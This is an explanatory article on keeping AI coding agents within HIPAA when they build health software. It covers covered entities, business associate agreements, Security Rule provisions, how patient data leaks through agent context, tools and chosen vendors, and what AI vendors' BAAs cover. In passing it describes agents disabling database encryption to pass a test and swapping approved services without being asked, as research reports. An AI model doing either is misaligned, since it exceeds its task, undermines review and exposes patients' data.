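# Keeping AI coding agents within HIPAA boundaries when they build health software

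## What does HIPAA require of health software, and who answers for a coding agent?

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the US federal law that governs how health care providers, health insurers and the companies working for them handle patients' information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed rules under it, and its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them. Two of those rules matter most for software. The Privacy Rule limits who may use and receive patient information. The Security Rule, which HHS adopted in 2003, requires safeguards for that information when it is in electronic form.

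AI coding agents now write, configure and deploy software of this kind. A coding agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, write code, execute commands and call other services. HHS's rules apply to any software that handles patient records for a regulated organisation, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. HHS wrote them for organisations and their staff, without coding agents in mind.

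### Whom the law binds

A clinic with three doctors might buy its scheduling and messaging software from a company of ten people. The definitions that place both under HIPAA are in § 160.103 of the federal regulations, under *General Administrative Requirements* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of those regulations.

The clinic is a *covered entity* if it sends health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions, such as insurance claims. Health plans are covered entities too, and so are clearinghouses, the companies that convert claims data between formats. A doctor who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an insurer can fall outside HIPAA.

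*Protected health information* (PHI) is information that relates to someone's health, care or payment for care and that a provider, health plan, employer or clearinghouse created or received. It must also identify the person or give "a reasonable basis to believe" it could. A row in the clinic's database with a phone number and the words "dermatology, Tuesday 10:15" is PHI, even after the patient's name is deleted, because the phone number still points to one patient. Some records are excluded, such as the employment records that the clinic holds as an employer. The Security Rule covers only PHI in electronic form, called *ePHI*.

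The software company is a *business associate* because it "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" PHI on the clinic's behalf. The word "maintains" means that storing PHI is enough. If the company keeps the clinic's database on servers rented from a cloud provider, the provider is its *subcontractor*, and the definition of a business associate includes subcontractors that hold PHI. An AI vendor becomes a business associate in the same way if PHI reaches its models in the course of the company's work for the clinic, but not if it receives only source code and invented patient records.

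Under § 164.308(b), in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the clinic may let the software company handle ePHI only if it first obtains "satisfactory assurances" in a written *business associate agreement* (BAA). The BAA must oblige the company to comply with the Security Rule, to bind its own subcontractors in the same way and to report security incidents to the clinic. The software company, rather than the clinic, needs a contract with the cloud provider. If a developer at the software company connects a new outside service, ePHI can therefore reach a vendor that no contract covers, without the clinic knowing.

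Business associates must also comply directly with the Security Rule. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR’s continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) reported that OCR settled in March 2026 with MMG Fusion, a software company that receives PHI from covered entities.

### One working session, two boundaries

Suppose a developer at the software company asks a coding agent to add a feature that texts every patient a reminder the day before an appointment. The program that runs the agent first loads any context files in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contain standing instructions. It sends those instructions, the request and a list of available tools to the language model, which usually runs on the AI vendor's servers. The model returns either text for the developer or a tool call, such as an instruction to open the file that defines the appointments table.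 The program carries out the call on the developer's machine or a rented one, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This cycle repeats, and over dozens or hundreds of turns the agent may search the code, edit files, install a library, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. With the right permissions, it may also change the server configuration and deploy the new version. The session ends when the model returns a final message without a tool call.

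Two features of this loop matter under HIPAA. Anything a tool returns, including the contents of files, logs and query results, normally goes to the model's host. The commands run with the permissions of the agent's account, which is often the developer's own.

An organisation's *compliance boundary* is the set of systems, vendors and features in which it may legally put PHI. A coding agent can move PHI outside that boundary in two ways.

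The first concerns the data the agent sees. In the reminder example, a test fails and the agent opens the log to find out why. The log contains forty real appointments, and opening it sends them to the AI vendor. If the company has no BAA with that vendor covering the product in use, the PHI has left the HIPAA boundary before any new code has run in the clinic.

The software the agent builds can also disclose patient data. The agent may work only with invented patients, and the AI vendor may never receive a real record, but the finished code could still send names, phone numbers and appointment times to a text-messaging company that has no contract with the software company. The disclosures would begin when the feature goes live and continue every evening until someone notices.

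Safeguards on what the agent reads do little to control what its code does with PHI. A BAA with the AI vendor does not cover the messaging company, and keeping real records away from the agent does not stop it from writing code that sends them somewhere. Nor does a careful review of the finished feature undo the agent's exposure to PHI in the log. A company that reports its coding agent as "HIPAA compliant" has usually addressed only the agent's own access to PHI. To cover the code as well, it needs a list of *approved data flows*, which are recorded paths for PHI, each with its data, source, destination, purpose, contract and safeguards.

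### The Security Rule, provision by provision

The Security Rule combines general standards with more specific "implementation specifications", each labelled *required* or *addressable*. An organisation must implement every required specification. For an addressable one, § 164.306(d) requires the organisation to assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its environment, and to implement it if so. If not, the organisation must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. When choosing measures, it must weigh its size and complexity, its technical capabilities, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks.

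Encryption, both of stored data and of data in transit, is the best-known addressable specification. If an agent switches off encryption on a database connection to get a failing test to pass, and the change reaches production, the organisation has departed from that specification without the assessment or written reason it needed to do so lawfully.

The starting point is § 164.308(a)(1), which requires a *risk analysis*, described in the eCFR text as an "accurate and thorough assessment of the potential risks and vulnerabilities" to the organisation's ePHI. It also requires *risk management*, meaning security measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable and appropriate level". Both are required specifications, as is the regular review of audit logs and access reports. It is hard to call a risk analysis thorough if it predates the coding agent, or if it lists the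 clinic's database but not the messaging company now receiving data from it.

The analysis also has to stay current. Under § 164.308(a)(8), the organisation must evaluate its safeguards periodically and "in response to environmental or operational changes affecting the security" of ePHI. The rule doesn't set an interval or list which changes qualify. That causes little trouble for a company that releases software four times a year, but an organisation whose agent can alter data flows several times in an afternoon has to decide for itself which changes require an evaluation.

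Among the technical safeguards in § 164.312, the *access control* standard, § 164.312(a), requires systems that hold ePHI to admit only people or "software programs that have been granted access rights". HHS did not have AI in mind when it adopted the rule in 2003, but the phrase fits a coding agent well. A program needs its own grant of access, and a developer's right to see patient records does not automatically extend to the tools on the developer's laptop. The standard also requires a unique identifier for each user. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", so it does not plainly require a separate identifier for a program. A separate identifier is still useful because an agent working under a developer's login leaves a record that looks exactly like the developer's.

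The *audit controls* standard, § 164.312(b), covers that record. It requires the organisation to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity in information systems that contain or use" ePHI, so keeping a log that nobody reads meets only part of the requirement. *Authentication*, § 164.312(d), requires procedures to verify that a person or entity seeking access "is the one claimed". Neither standard has implementation specifications, so there is no addressable option and the organisation must meet the standard itself.

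*Transmission security*, § 164.312(e), requires technical measures to "guard against unauthorized access" to ePHI while it travels over a network. Its two specifications, integrity controls and encryption, are addressable. The provision does not determine whether the recipient may lawfully receive the data. An agent that sends appointment data over an encrypted connection to a company without a BAA has addressed the risk of eavesdropping but not the larger problem, which is the missing BAA.

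Finally, § 164.316 requires *documentation*. The organisation must have written policies and a written record of every action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document. It must keep these documents for six years from their creation or from the date they were last in effect, whichever is later. It must also review them periodically and update them "in response to environmental or operational changes", nearly the same trigger as for the evaluation. A data-flow diagram that predates the agent's last fifty changes is therefore a compliance problem, even if every one of those changes was harmless.

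### Who answers for what the agent does

A coding agent is not a legal person. For HIPAA's purposes, the eCFR definition of "person" covers human beings, trusts and estates, partnerships, corporations, professional associations, and any "other entity, public or private". The last phrase is broad, but everything listed before it is either a human being or a body that can sign a contract and pay a penalty, and a coding agent can do neither in its own name.

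A business associate is by definition a person, so an organisation cannot sign a BAA with an agent, only with the company that supplies it. Members of the workforce are also persons, so an agent is legally part of the organisation's equipment, not an employee it can train, sanction and blame. Under the same definitions, a disclosure is any way in which information gets out of the organisation that holds it, including "provision of access", whether or not a human intended it. When the agent's command sends forty appointments to an outside server, the software company has therefore disclosed them.

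HIPAA uses "agent" to mean a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control, not a coding agent. Under § 160.402(c), in the eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties*, a covered entity is liable for violations by its agents, "including a workforce member or business associate, acting within the scope of the agency". The provision applies the federal common law of agency. In our example, whether the clinic must pay for the software company's violation depends largely on how far the clinic controls the company's work. The software company can likewise be liable for violations by a subcontractor that acts as its agent.

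A coding agent is not an agent in this sense, because agency is a relationship between persons. On the wording of the rule, a software company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its coding agent acted outside "the scope of the agency" when it used real records against instructions. Scope matters only when the law attributes one person's act to another, and here the company is the only person involved. The duty to safeguard ePHI is the company's own. Its instructions to the coding agent may show that it took some care, but they don't relieve it of that duty.

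The size of a penalty depends on what the organisation knew, or would have known with "reasonable diligence". Before HHS's annual inflation adjustments, the minimum is $100 for a violation the organisation could not have known about and $50,000 for one it committed through willful neglect and failed to correct within 30 days. The cap, also before inflation adjustments, is $1.5 million a year for identical violations, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate one. HHS cannot impose a penalty if there was no willful neglect and the organisation fixed the problem within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it.

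For agent-built software a good deal hangs on "should have known". The 30 days can start before anyone at the company has noticed anything. If a glance at the outbound traffic would have revealed the messaging company in the first week, a company that first looked in the sixth month will struggle to show that its time began then. (A disclosure can also trigger a separate duty to assess it as a breach and notify patients.)

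### The unfinished rewrite of the Security Rule

All the provisions above are current law. HHS proposed a far-reaching revision of the Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalized it. The revision is now projected for July 2027, according to the government's regulatory tracker (Bourque, 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). An earlier target of May 2026 passed without action (Alston & Bird, 2026, *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*).

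The proposal would remove much of the present flexibility by making nearly all specifications required. It would mandate encryption, multi-factor authentication and network segmentation, along with a written inventory of technology and a map of how ePHI moves through it. The proposal drew more than 4,700 public comments, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). The association represents companies that make electronic health record software, so it has a stake in the outcome. It estimated that compliance would take a single developer of such software more than 12,700 hours, and complained that the definition of a relevant system could cover a whole enterprise if one line of business handles ePHI.

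It is uncertain which proposals will survive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) predicted that HHS would finalise only some of them, probably the less controversial ones. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, told a conference that the office would weigh the changes against the administration's call for "common sense regulation", according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). As late as November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources* (2026) still treated a second proposal, rather than a final rule, as a possible next step. The July 2027 date is a projection, and HHS has already missed an earlier projected date. Even if HHS meets this one, organisations get at least 180 days after a rule takes effect before they must comply, so no new duty could bind them before the last days of 2027.

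Web pages are unreliable on this point. Kiteworks' *AI Agents, HIPAA, and the PHI Access Problem*, a security vendor's article, refers to "the 2025 Security Rule amendments" as if they were in force. It also interprets the audit controls standard as requiring a tamper-evident log of each operation, which may be good practice but isn't in the regulation's text. CCSB's *HIPAA Update* (2026) gave a now outdated date of May 2026 for the final rule. It also presented the protection of ePHI in AI training data as something the proposal would establish, but the existing definition of PHI already covers identifiable health information in any medium, including training data.

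Confusion also arises because HHS finalised changes to a different HIPAA rule, the Privacy Rule, in 2026. According to *HIPAA Privacy Rule*, a review that the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in December, HHS published the changes on November 19, 2026, and they take effect on January 19, 2027. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) explains that they halve the time a covered entity has to answer a patient's request for records, from 30 days to 15, and allow extra time to amend qualifying BAAs. Covered entities must comply 180 days after the effective date, which falls in July 2027, the month now projected for the Security Rule. Anyone who reads that "the new HIPAA rule" applies from July 2027 should check which rule the writer means.

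OCR does not appear to have issued guidance on AI agents as of early December 2026. Its January newsletter covered system hardening and security baselines, according to Baker Donelson's *OCR's Latest HIPAA Guidance*. The press releases that HHS listed for OCR between May and July covered ransomware settlements, web accessibility and OCR's restructuring, among other topics. The nearest thing to advice for a company with a coding agent is a video on risk management that OCR released in April. Mintz's *OCR Video Emphasizes Ongoing Risk Management Under the HIPAA Security Rule* (2026) interprets the video to mean that OCR expects measures that actually reduce risk and will not accept a one-time paper exercise as risk management.

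## How can patient data leave approved systems when an agent writes the code?

Work on a single feature can expose patient data in four ways. While a coding agent works, the data can reach an outside company in the text sent to the model or in requests from the agent's tools. Once the software is running, its code may send the data to a vendor, or a misconfigured setting may leave the data open to anyone who finds the right address.

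### What goes to the model

PHI enters the model's *context*, the text it receives at each turn, whenever a tool result contains PHI. The log of forty real appointments was an obvious case, but more routine tool results can contain PHI too.

Suppose a developer copies the production database to investigate a bug and leaves the file in the project folder. Months later, the agent searches the folder for "appointment" to find the booking code, and the search prints every matching line, including several hundred from the database copy. Test fixtures, the sample records that automated tests run against, cause the same problem if someone filled them with real patient records because invented ones didn't reproduce a bug. The fixtures stay among the source code, and after a year nobody remembers that they describe real people.

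Error messages can leak data even when no one is careless. If a program tries to store a duplicate email address in a field that requires unique values, PostgreSQL, a widely used database, normally returns an error that includes the address. The test runner prints the error, and the agent reads it to fix the failed test.

If a patient's row enters the conversation early, the agent may send it to the model's host dozens of times. The contract with the host largely determines whether this is lawful. OpenAI requires a BAA before a customer puts PHI through its API. Under Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, coverage of the coding agent Claude Code varies by feature and applies only to enterprise organisations with the HIPAA configuration in place. Developers who sign in to Claude Code with a personal subscription are not covered.

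### What the agent's tools send

Some tool calls send model-written text, such as a web search query, to an outside service. An agent stuck on the duplicate-address error may search for the exact error message, including the patient's email address, which the search company then holds. An agent connected to an issue tracker can also file a bug report and attach twenty lines of log as evidence, which copies the patient data in those lines into the tracker.

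The search company and the issue tracker's provider are separate businesses from the AI vendor, so the AI vendor's BAA doesn't cover them. If the AI vendor runs the search tool itself, its BAA may or may not cover that feature.

Connectors also bring PHI into the model's context. If an agent is connected to the production database and a developer asks why one patient received two reminders, the agent will run a query and pass that patient's rows to the model. Making the connector read-only is worth doing because it stops the agent from altering records, but the agent can still disclose them by reading them.

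### An appointment reminder, traced

Suppose the clinic's patient portal is built on Next.js, a common framework for web applications. A developer at the software company asks the agent to email each patient the day before an appointment and to report any failures. The agent installs Resend, an email-sending service, and Sentry, which collects error reports. The agent also adds a schedule to the settings for Vercel, which hosts the portal, so that the reminder function runs at six every evening. All the tests use invented patients, and they pass.

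| Component | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Resend (email) | Patient's name and email address, clinic's name, appointment time, full text of the message | Every evening, for each patient with an appointment the next day |
| Sentry (errors) | The error message and its place in the code; depending on the settings, also the web request, the signed-in user and the values the program was handling | Only when something fails |
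| Vercel (hosting) | Everything the portal's server code handles, including the appointment list that the reminder function loads and whatever it prints to its log | From the first deployment with real data |

The Sentry flow is the hardest to spot. Anyone who reviews the email code will see an address going to Resend. The error tracker may appear only as a few lines of set-up with no patient data anywhere near them, and in testing, where nothing fails, it receives nothing. Then one evening an appointment record has a malformed date, the function crashes, and the record may travel to Sentry inside the error report. (Advertising and analytics trackers on web pages can disclose data in a similar way, from the visitor's browser.)

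All three companies would hold PHI on behalf of the software company, so it needs a BAA with each of them. HIPAA practice recognises a "conduit" exception for carriers such as the post office, but Taylor, in *HIPAA Compliance on Vercel*, describes it as very limited. It applies to pure transmission services that store data only temporarily along the way, and Taylor puts Vercel outside it. It would be unwise to treat Resend, the email service, as a conduit either, because its terms give it a licence to store and modify what customers send.

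Resend's *Enterprise Terms and Conditions* forbid customers to submit PHI unless their order form expressly permits it and both parties have signed a BAA. A customer who sends PHI without that permission breaches the contract, in addition to any HIPAA violation, and Resend accepts no liability for the data. A developer who signs up online with a credit card is unlikely to have a negotiated order form. But the agent needs only an API key, the password a program uses to call a service, so a test email can succeed even if there is no BAA.

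Switching email services may make things worse. Twilio SendGrid, a competitor, bars covered entities and business associates from using it for anything that involves PHI. Customer.io, a messaging platform, lets customers request a BAA, but its guide *HIPAA compliance and privacy regulations* still advises them not to put PHI in messages. The guide also tells customers who send texts through their own Twilio account to sign a BAA with Twilio. A cautious company might therefore shorten the reminder to "You have an appointment tomorrow; sign in for details." This protects the patient's privacy if someone else reads the inbox, but the company still needs a BAA because the email service receives data showing that the recipient is a patient of the clinic.

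Vercel's terms are easier to meet. Taylor says enterprise customers can sign a BAA and customers on the cheaper Pro plan can buy one as an add-on from their billing page. Vercel's *HIPAA BAAs are now available to Pro teams* confirms that no enterprise contract is necessary. Taylor lists only those two plans, so a prototype that went live on a free account isn't covered by a BAA. The agreement covers Vercel's functions, storage and build system. If another company provides the portal's database, that company needs its own BAA.

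Before error reporting goes live, the software company should get the same two answers from Sentry in writing: whether it will sign a BAA, and on which plan. The plan matters because some vendors sign only for certain subscriptions. According to Auth0's *HIPAA / BAA Agreement for Self-Service Subscription*, the login service offers a BAA only with enterprise subscriptions. A team with a self-service account could therefore learn that Auth0 signs BAAs and wrongly assume that its own account is eligible.

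### Who picked the vendors?

The example is realistic in that the developer never mentioned Resend, Sentry or Vercel. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code open-ended requests, such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?", in four small new projects without naming a tool. They collected 2,430 responses from three models and could identify a main pick in 2,073. Vercel was among the hosting picks every time in the JavaScript web projects. Sentry made up 63% of the picks for monitoring and error tracking, and Resend made up 63% of those for email. SendGrid was rarely the main choice but appeared 55 times as the alternative.

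The picks depended heavily on the project. In the Next.js application, Resend's share rose to 88%, while in the Python one the models most often wrote their own email code and deployed to a different host, Railway. Only 136 responses, under 6%, asked a clarifying question instead of making a pick, and the example that Ong and Vikati print is about expected traffic. Some prompts asked for a recommendation ("what should i use") and others asked the agent to build something, but both ended in much the same way, with a vendor that the developer hadn't named.

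Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, sells makers of developer tools measurements of how often agents choose their products and advice on being chosen more often, so it benefits if vendors believe these choices matter. Another weakness is that Claude Code itself extracted the picks from the responses, with about 85% accuracy in a manual check of fifty. However, Amplifying published the prompts and raw responses, and the most popular tools lead by too much for errors of that size to explain.

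Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the prompts on Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 and found the same three vendors ahead, with smaller shares of their categories (Vercel 50%, Resend 52%, Sentry 47%). Custom code had grown to 21.4% of all picks, from about 11% for the oldest model in the comparison. Custom code seems safer for HIPAA purposes because it sends nothing to a new vendor, but about a third of the custom builds named a vendor as the future upgrade. One home-made error logger came with a note that a single call would switch it to Sentry without changes elsewhere. If a later session made that one-line change, it would create a new disclosure of patient data.

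A company that changes its coding agent may also find different vendors in its next feature. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code had the same top pick in only seven of twelve categories, and in six of those the pick was custom code. By October, Amplifying was reporting that OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, built apps on OpenAI's own platform by default instead of on outside services.

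Dots fits a pattern that Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) measured in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* with a benchmark called VIBENCH. It has 20 programming scenarios, such as sending messages, transcribing speech and storing documents, for which several cloud companies offer a suitable service. They tested ten models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba, which own or are closely tied to such services, and three models with no such tie. For each scenario, they took the rate at which a Google model, for example, chose Google's services and subtracted the average rate for the three unaffiliated models. This adjusts for services that may be popular with every model for good reasons.

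Six of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference for their maker's services when they answered in a single reply. The largest preference was 18.8 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the models worked as agents, using tools to build a ten-file project, the preference rose from 18.8 to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 12.2 to 30.8 for Amazon's Nova Pro, and from 7.9 to 18.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Showing the models a list of the alternatives did not reliably reduce the preference.

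An early choice of provider also carries over to unrelated parts of a project. Four of the ten files dealt with tasks unrelated to the first file's, such as translating text or saving notes. In the runs where Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in those four. That could be because the model had planned the whole project at the start, so Catal and colleagues also gave out the tasks one at a time, with the later ones hidden. In that comparison, the figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 94.6% to 75.5%, which is still high.

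If a health software company already has a BAA with Google, an agent that uses only Google services is safer than one that sends PHI to five vendors. But after a reviewer approves a Google messaging service in the first file, the agent may add a Google translation service in the seventh, and the BAA has to cover that service too.

An agent can also replace a vendor that somebody has already approved. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven models code that used a particular service and asked them to do routine tasks such as debugging it or adding a function. In 2.0% of about 571,000 responses, the model swapped the service for another company's without being asked. One of the researchers had seen this happen in practice when Gemini 1.5 Flash, asked to debug a program, replaced its speech-recognition tool with a paid one from Google. The models made the most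 swaps when debugging code or translating it into another programming language. They made swaps in only 0.3% of cases when adding a function, which is the closest match to the reminder request.

Those models are old, and each gave a single reply with no tools, so the 2.0% is a poor guide to the rate today. The tests of possible remedies may be a better guide. On a smaller set of prompts, chosen to include many that had triggered swaps before, an explicit instruction to use the original service cut the swap rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Depending on the model, 3% to 15% of responses still changed the service. In a separate test, 87% of human participants accepted the code without noticing the change.

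None of these studies used health software, and none of the researchers checked whether the chosen vendors would sign a BAA. VIBENCH included no Claude models. An agent that works on a project full of medical terms, with a list of approved vendors in its context file, might choose differently. The research does show that a new recipient of data can enter a project without a person naming it. How often that recipient has no BAA in a working clinic portal is still unknown.

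### What the agent's settings leave open

Patient data can also get out with no vendor involved. The agent writes the configuration as well as the program, including who may read a storage folder, which network addresses may reach the database, and whether a visitor must log in to see a page. A permissive setting is often the quickest way to clear an error. If the portal can't open an uploaded insurance card, making the whole folder public lets the feature work in a demonstration, but it also lets anyone read the other files in the folder.

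The reminder schedule carries a risk of this kind. Every evening, Vercel calls a web address to start the function that sends the reminders. Suppose the agent wrote that function to return a list of the sent reminders for debugging, but didn't add a check on who is calling. Anyone who finds the address can then read the next day's appointments, and each visit sends the reminders again.

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested what agents do when nobody specifies the security. Claude Code and Codex each built the same application, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's area, three times in each of two frameworks. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 attack tests against the twelve applications. With FastAPI, a Python framework that handles much of the security automatically, the applications passed 92% to 96% of the tests of stated requirements. With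 Next.js, which the clinic's portal uses, they passed about 74% on average, and single runs ranged from 56% to 92%. Access to the administrator's area, among other things, worked in some Next.js runs and failed in others.

The agents added little protection that the prompts had not requested. None of the twelve applications limited repeated login attempts, so an attacker could keep guessing a patient's password. Both agents also left FastAPI's automatic description of the application public, which gives a stranger a full list of the addresses to try. Five static analysis tools, which look for flaws and vulnerable components without running the program, found nothing in any of the twelve. Three runs per combination is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a protection missing from all twelve applications. The problem is more pressing because newer models tend to write custom code.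 Fable 5 wrote its own login system in 64% of the cases where Amplifying could identify a choice.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports similar gaps in a test by the security company DryRun, which had Claude, Codex and Gemini agents build features for two applications from ordinary product specifications. A browser game that began with no known flaws ended with six to eight, depending on the agent. The other application began with nine and ended with 13 under Claude, 11 under Gemini and eight under Codex. DryRun sells code review and used its own product to count the flaws.

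Datadog Security Labs' *Putting models to the secure coding test* reports an *insecure direct object reference* in an application built by the coding model Composer 2.5. A program with this flaw checks that a user has signed in but not that the requested record belongs to that user. If the clinic's portal had this flaw, a patient who changed appointment 4107 to 4108 in the address bar would see someone else's visit. Limiting which outside services the portal may contact would not stop this, because the request would come from a genuine account over an encrypted connection.

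## What does a business associate agreement with an AI vendor cover?

When the agent opened the log with forty real appointments, it sent them to the AI vendor. Even if the software company had already signed a BAA with that vendor, the agreement might not cover the disclosure. Coverage would depend on whether the developer used a terminal or a code editor, which account they had signed in with, and which settings an administrator had applied.

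### What the contract must contain

The Privacy Rule sets out the contents of a BAA in § 164.504(e), which HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) condenses into ten requirements. Most of them restrict the vendor. The contract must state which uses and disclosures of PHI it permits, and rule out all others except those the law requires. The vendor must apply appropriate safeguards, including the Security Rule's for ePHI, and must report any use or disclosure that the contract doesn't allow. It must make its internal practices and books available to HHS. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible. The customer must also be able to end the contract if the vendor violates a material term.

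The vendor must also help when a patient asks for a copy of a record, a correction or a list of disclosures. If the vendor takes over one of the covered entity's duties under the Privacy Rule, it must follow the rules for that duty. And it must bind any subcontractor that has access to the PHI.

AI vendors reduce some of these duties by restricting what the customer may do. OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of its BAA, prohibits customers from keeping PHI on its services as part of a *designated record set*. A designated record set consists of the medical, billing and other records that a provider uses to make decisions about patients, and patients have rights to copies and corrections of them. OpenAI's BAA covers its file storage, but if a coding agent built a feature that kept the clinic's visit notes only there, the software company would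 be breaking a condition of the BAA.

The same guide bans PHI from support requests, including screenshots and attachments. A developer who reports a fault in Codex and attaches a log containing PHI breaks the terms, even if the session itself complied with them.

### The chain of subcontractors

A contract between a business associate and its subcontractor must meet the same ten requirements. The duty to report security incidents also applies under every contract in the chain, according to FindLaw's copy of the Security Rule. The AI vendor therefore needs its own BAA with any company that holds the PHI on its behalf.

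Each subcontractor must agree to the same restrictions and conditions that bind the company above it. This is awkward when the subcontractor uses a standard contract. For example, the BAA that an organisation accepts online in Anthropic's *HIPAA-ready Enterprise plans* can't be modified. If the clinic's BAA requires its software company to keep all PHI in the United States and report incidents within five days, the company must check that Anthropic's terms are at least as strict on both points before accepting them. If they aren't, the company can negotiate with the clinic or Anthropic, or keep the clinic's PHI away from the agent.

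The customer remains responsible after signing the BAA. Under § 164.504(e), as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a covered entity can itself be out of compliance if it knew of a pattern of activity by its business associate that amounted to a material breach. The covered entity must take reasonable steps to end the breach and, if those fail, end the contract where feasible. A business associate has the same duty towards its subcontractors.

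OpenAI lets one customer handle the PHI of several covered entities, but the customer must hold the necessary permissions from each. If it loses permission to use one clinic's data, for example because the clinic leaves, it must delete every conversation and uploaded file that contains that clinic's PHI. A software company that serves twenty clinics could find this difficult if it hasn't recorded which agent sessions used which clinic's data.

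### When the vendor counts as a business associate

Under HHS's guidance on cloud computing, last reviewed in 2022, a cloud provider that holds ePHI for a regulated customer is a business associate even if the data is encrypted and the provider has no key. HHS wrote this with storage and hosting in mind, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to a company that hosts a language model, since the model has to process readable text. The conduit exception covers only transmission, so it doesn't apply to the model's host.

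A provider that holds ePHI for a customer is a business associate even if it hasn't signed a BAA. A customer that puts ePHI on a service without a BAA violates HIPAA, and OCR has settled a case of this kind, but the provider must still follow the HIPAA rules. HHS accepts that a provider may not know what a customer has uploaded, and the 30-day period for correcting a violation without penalty applies to providers too. Once the provider knows it has ePHI, it must either comply with the rules or securely return or destroy the data.

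An AI vendor can become a business associate even if PHI reaches it through a feature its BAA excludes. The vendor may then have legal duties, but the customer has no contract covering the disclosure. The customer can still use the BAA's list of covered features to see where the vendor has agreed to receive PHI.

Vendors list covered services by feature because a single product can send data to different places. The vendor can promise safeguards, incident reports and deletion for its own servers, but not for those of an issue tracker that the agent reaches through a connector. Vendors may also release new features before anyone has checked them against those promises. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* defines "Eligible Services" as a few named products plus any others that OpenAI identifies in writing, so the agreement does not cover a feature that nobody has mentioned.

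The contract can also make the customer responsible for some security features. If the customer fails to use them, HHS considers that important in any investigation of either party, and it doesn't hold the provider responsible for failures that are solely the customer's. A vendor's configuration guide is therefore worth reading partly to see which failures the customer would be responsible for. OCR doesn't certify or endorse products, so customers can't rely on official approval instead. HIPAA doesn't entitle a customer to audit its cloud provider, but the customer can ask for that right in the contract.

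### What Anthropic's agreement covers

On an Enterprise plan, the organisation's Primary Owner can accept Anthropic's BAA in the settings, where a checkmark then confirms that HIPAA is enabled. Anthropic warns that accepting the BAA doesn't by itself cover Claude Code. The organisation also needs either a further setting called the HIPAA configuration or zero data retention.

The Primary Owner applies the HIPAA configuration to Claude Code and to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, at the same time. The configuration is permanent, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that have an Anthropic account team. Once it is in place, the BAA covers Claude Code in the terminal and in the Code tab of the desktop application. Developers must sign in with their Enterprise account, and Claude Code must connect directly to Anthropic.

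*Zero data retention* (ZDR) means that the vendor doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. Anthropic applies ZDR to Claude Code's calls to the model, but only for accounts that qualify. Even under ZDR, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it can hold cached data for its structured outputs feature for up to 24 hours.

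Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't remove the need for a business associate agreement. A vendor that keeps no PHI still receives and processes it, rather than only transmitting it. ZDR also doesn't affect the copies that Claude Code stores on the developer's computer.

The choice between the two routes affects which models developers can use. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* explains that some models, including Claude Fable 5, require 30 days of data retention as a safety measure. An organisation with ZDR can't use them in Claude Code unless Anthropic has expressly authorised it, while one with the HIPAA configuration can. (Anthropic calls these "Covered Models", an unlucky name, since a developer can easily use a Covered Model in a way that the BAA doesn't cover.)

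A small company may be unable to meet all of these conditions. Suppose our ten-person software company buys an Enterprise plan online, accepts the BAA and sees the checkmark. It has no account team, so it can't apply the HIPAA configuration, and it may not qualify for ZDR. Its BAA with Anthropic is then valid and covers chat, but not its coding agent.

API keys cause a similar problem. If the clinic's portal uses Claude to summarise patients' messages, the software company may have a "HIPAA-ready" API organisation, an account that Anthropic has set up for PHI. Claude Code isn't an eligible service in that organisation, though a developer might reasonably assume that a key from it is the safest one to use. Claude Code needs an API organisation with ZDR, and Anthropic doesn't allow ZDR and HIPAA readiness in the same one. A company that wants both needs two organisations, and each BAA covers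 only the organisation that accepted it.

Even in a session that meets all these conditions, coverage varies by feature. Under Anthropic's table, the BAA covers the built-in web search, so an agent that searches for an error message containing a patient's email address stays within the agreement. It also covers scheduled tasks that run on the developer's computer and the notes that Claude Code keeps between sessions. The HIPAA configuration switches off many other features, including cloud sessions, remote control from a phone, the tool that fetches web pages, feedback reports and crash reports to outside companies.

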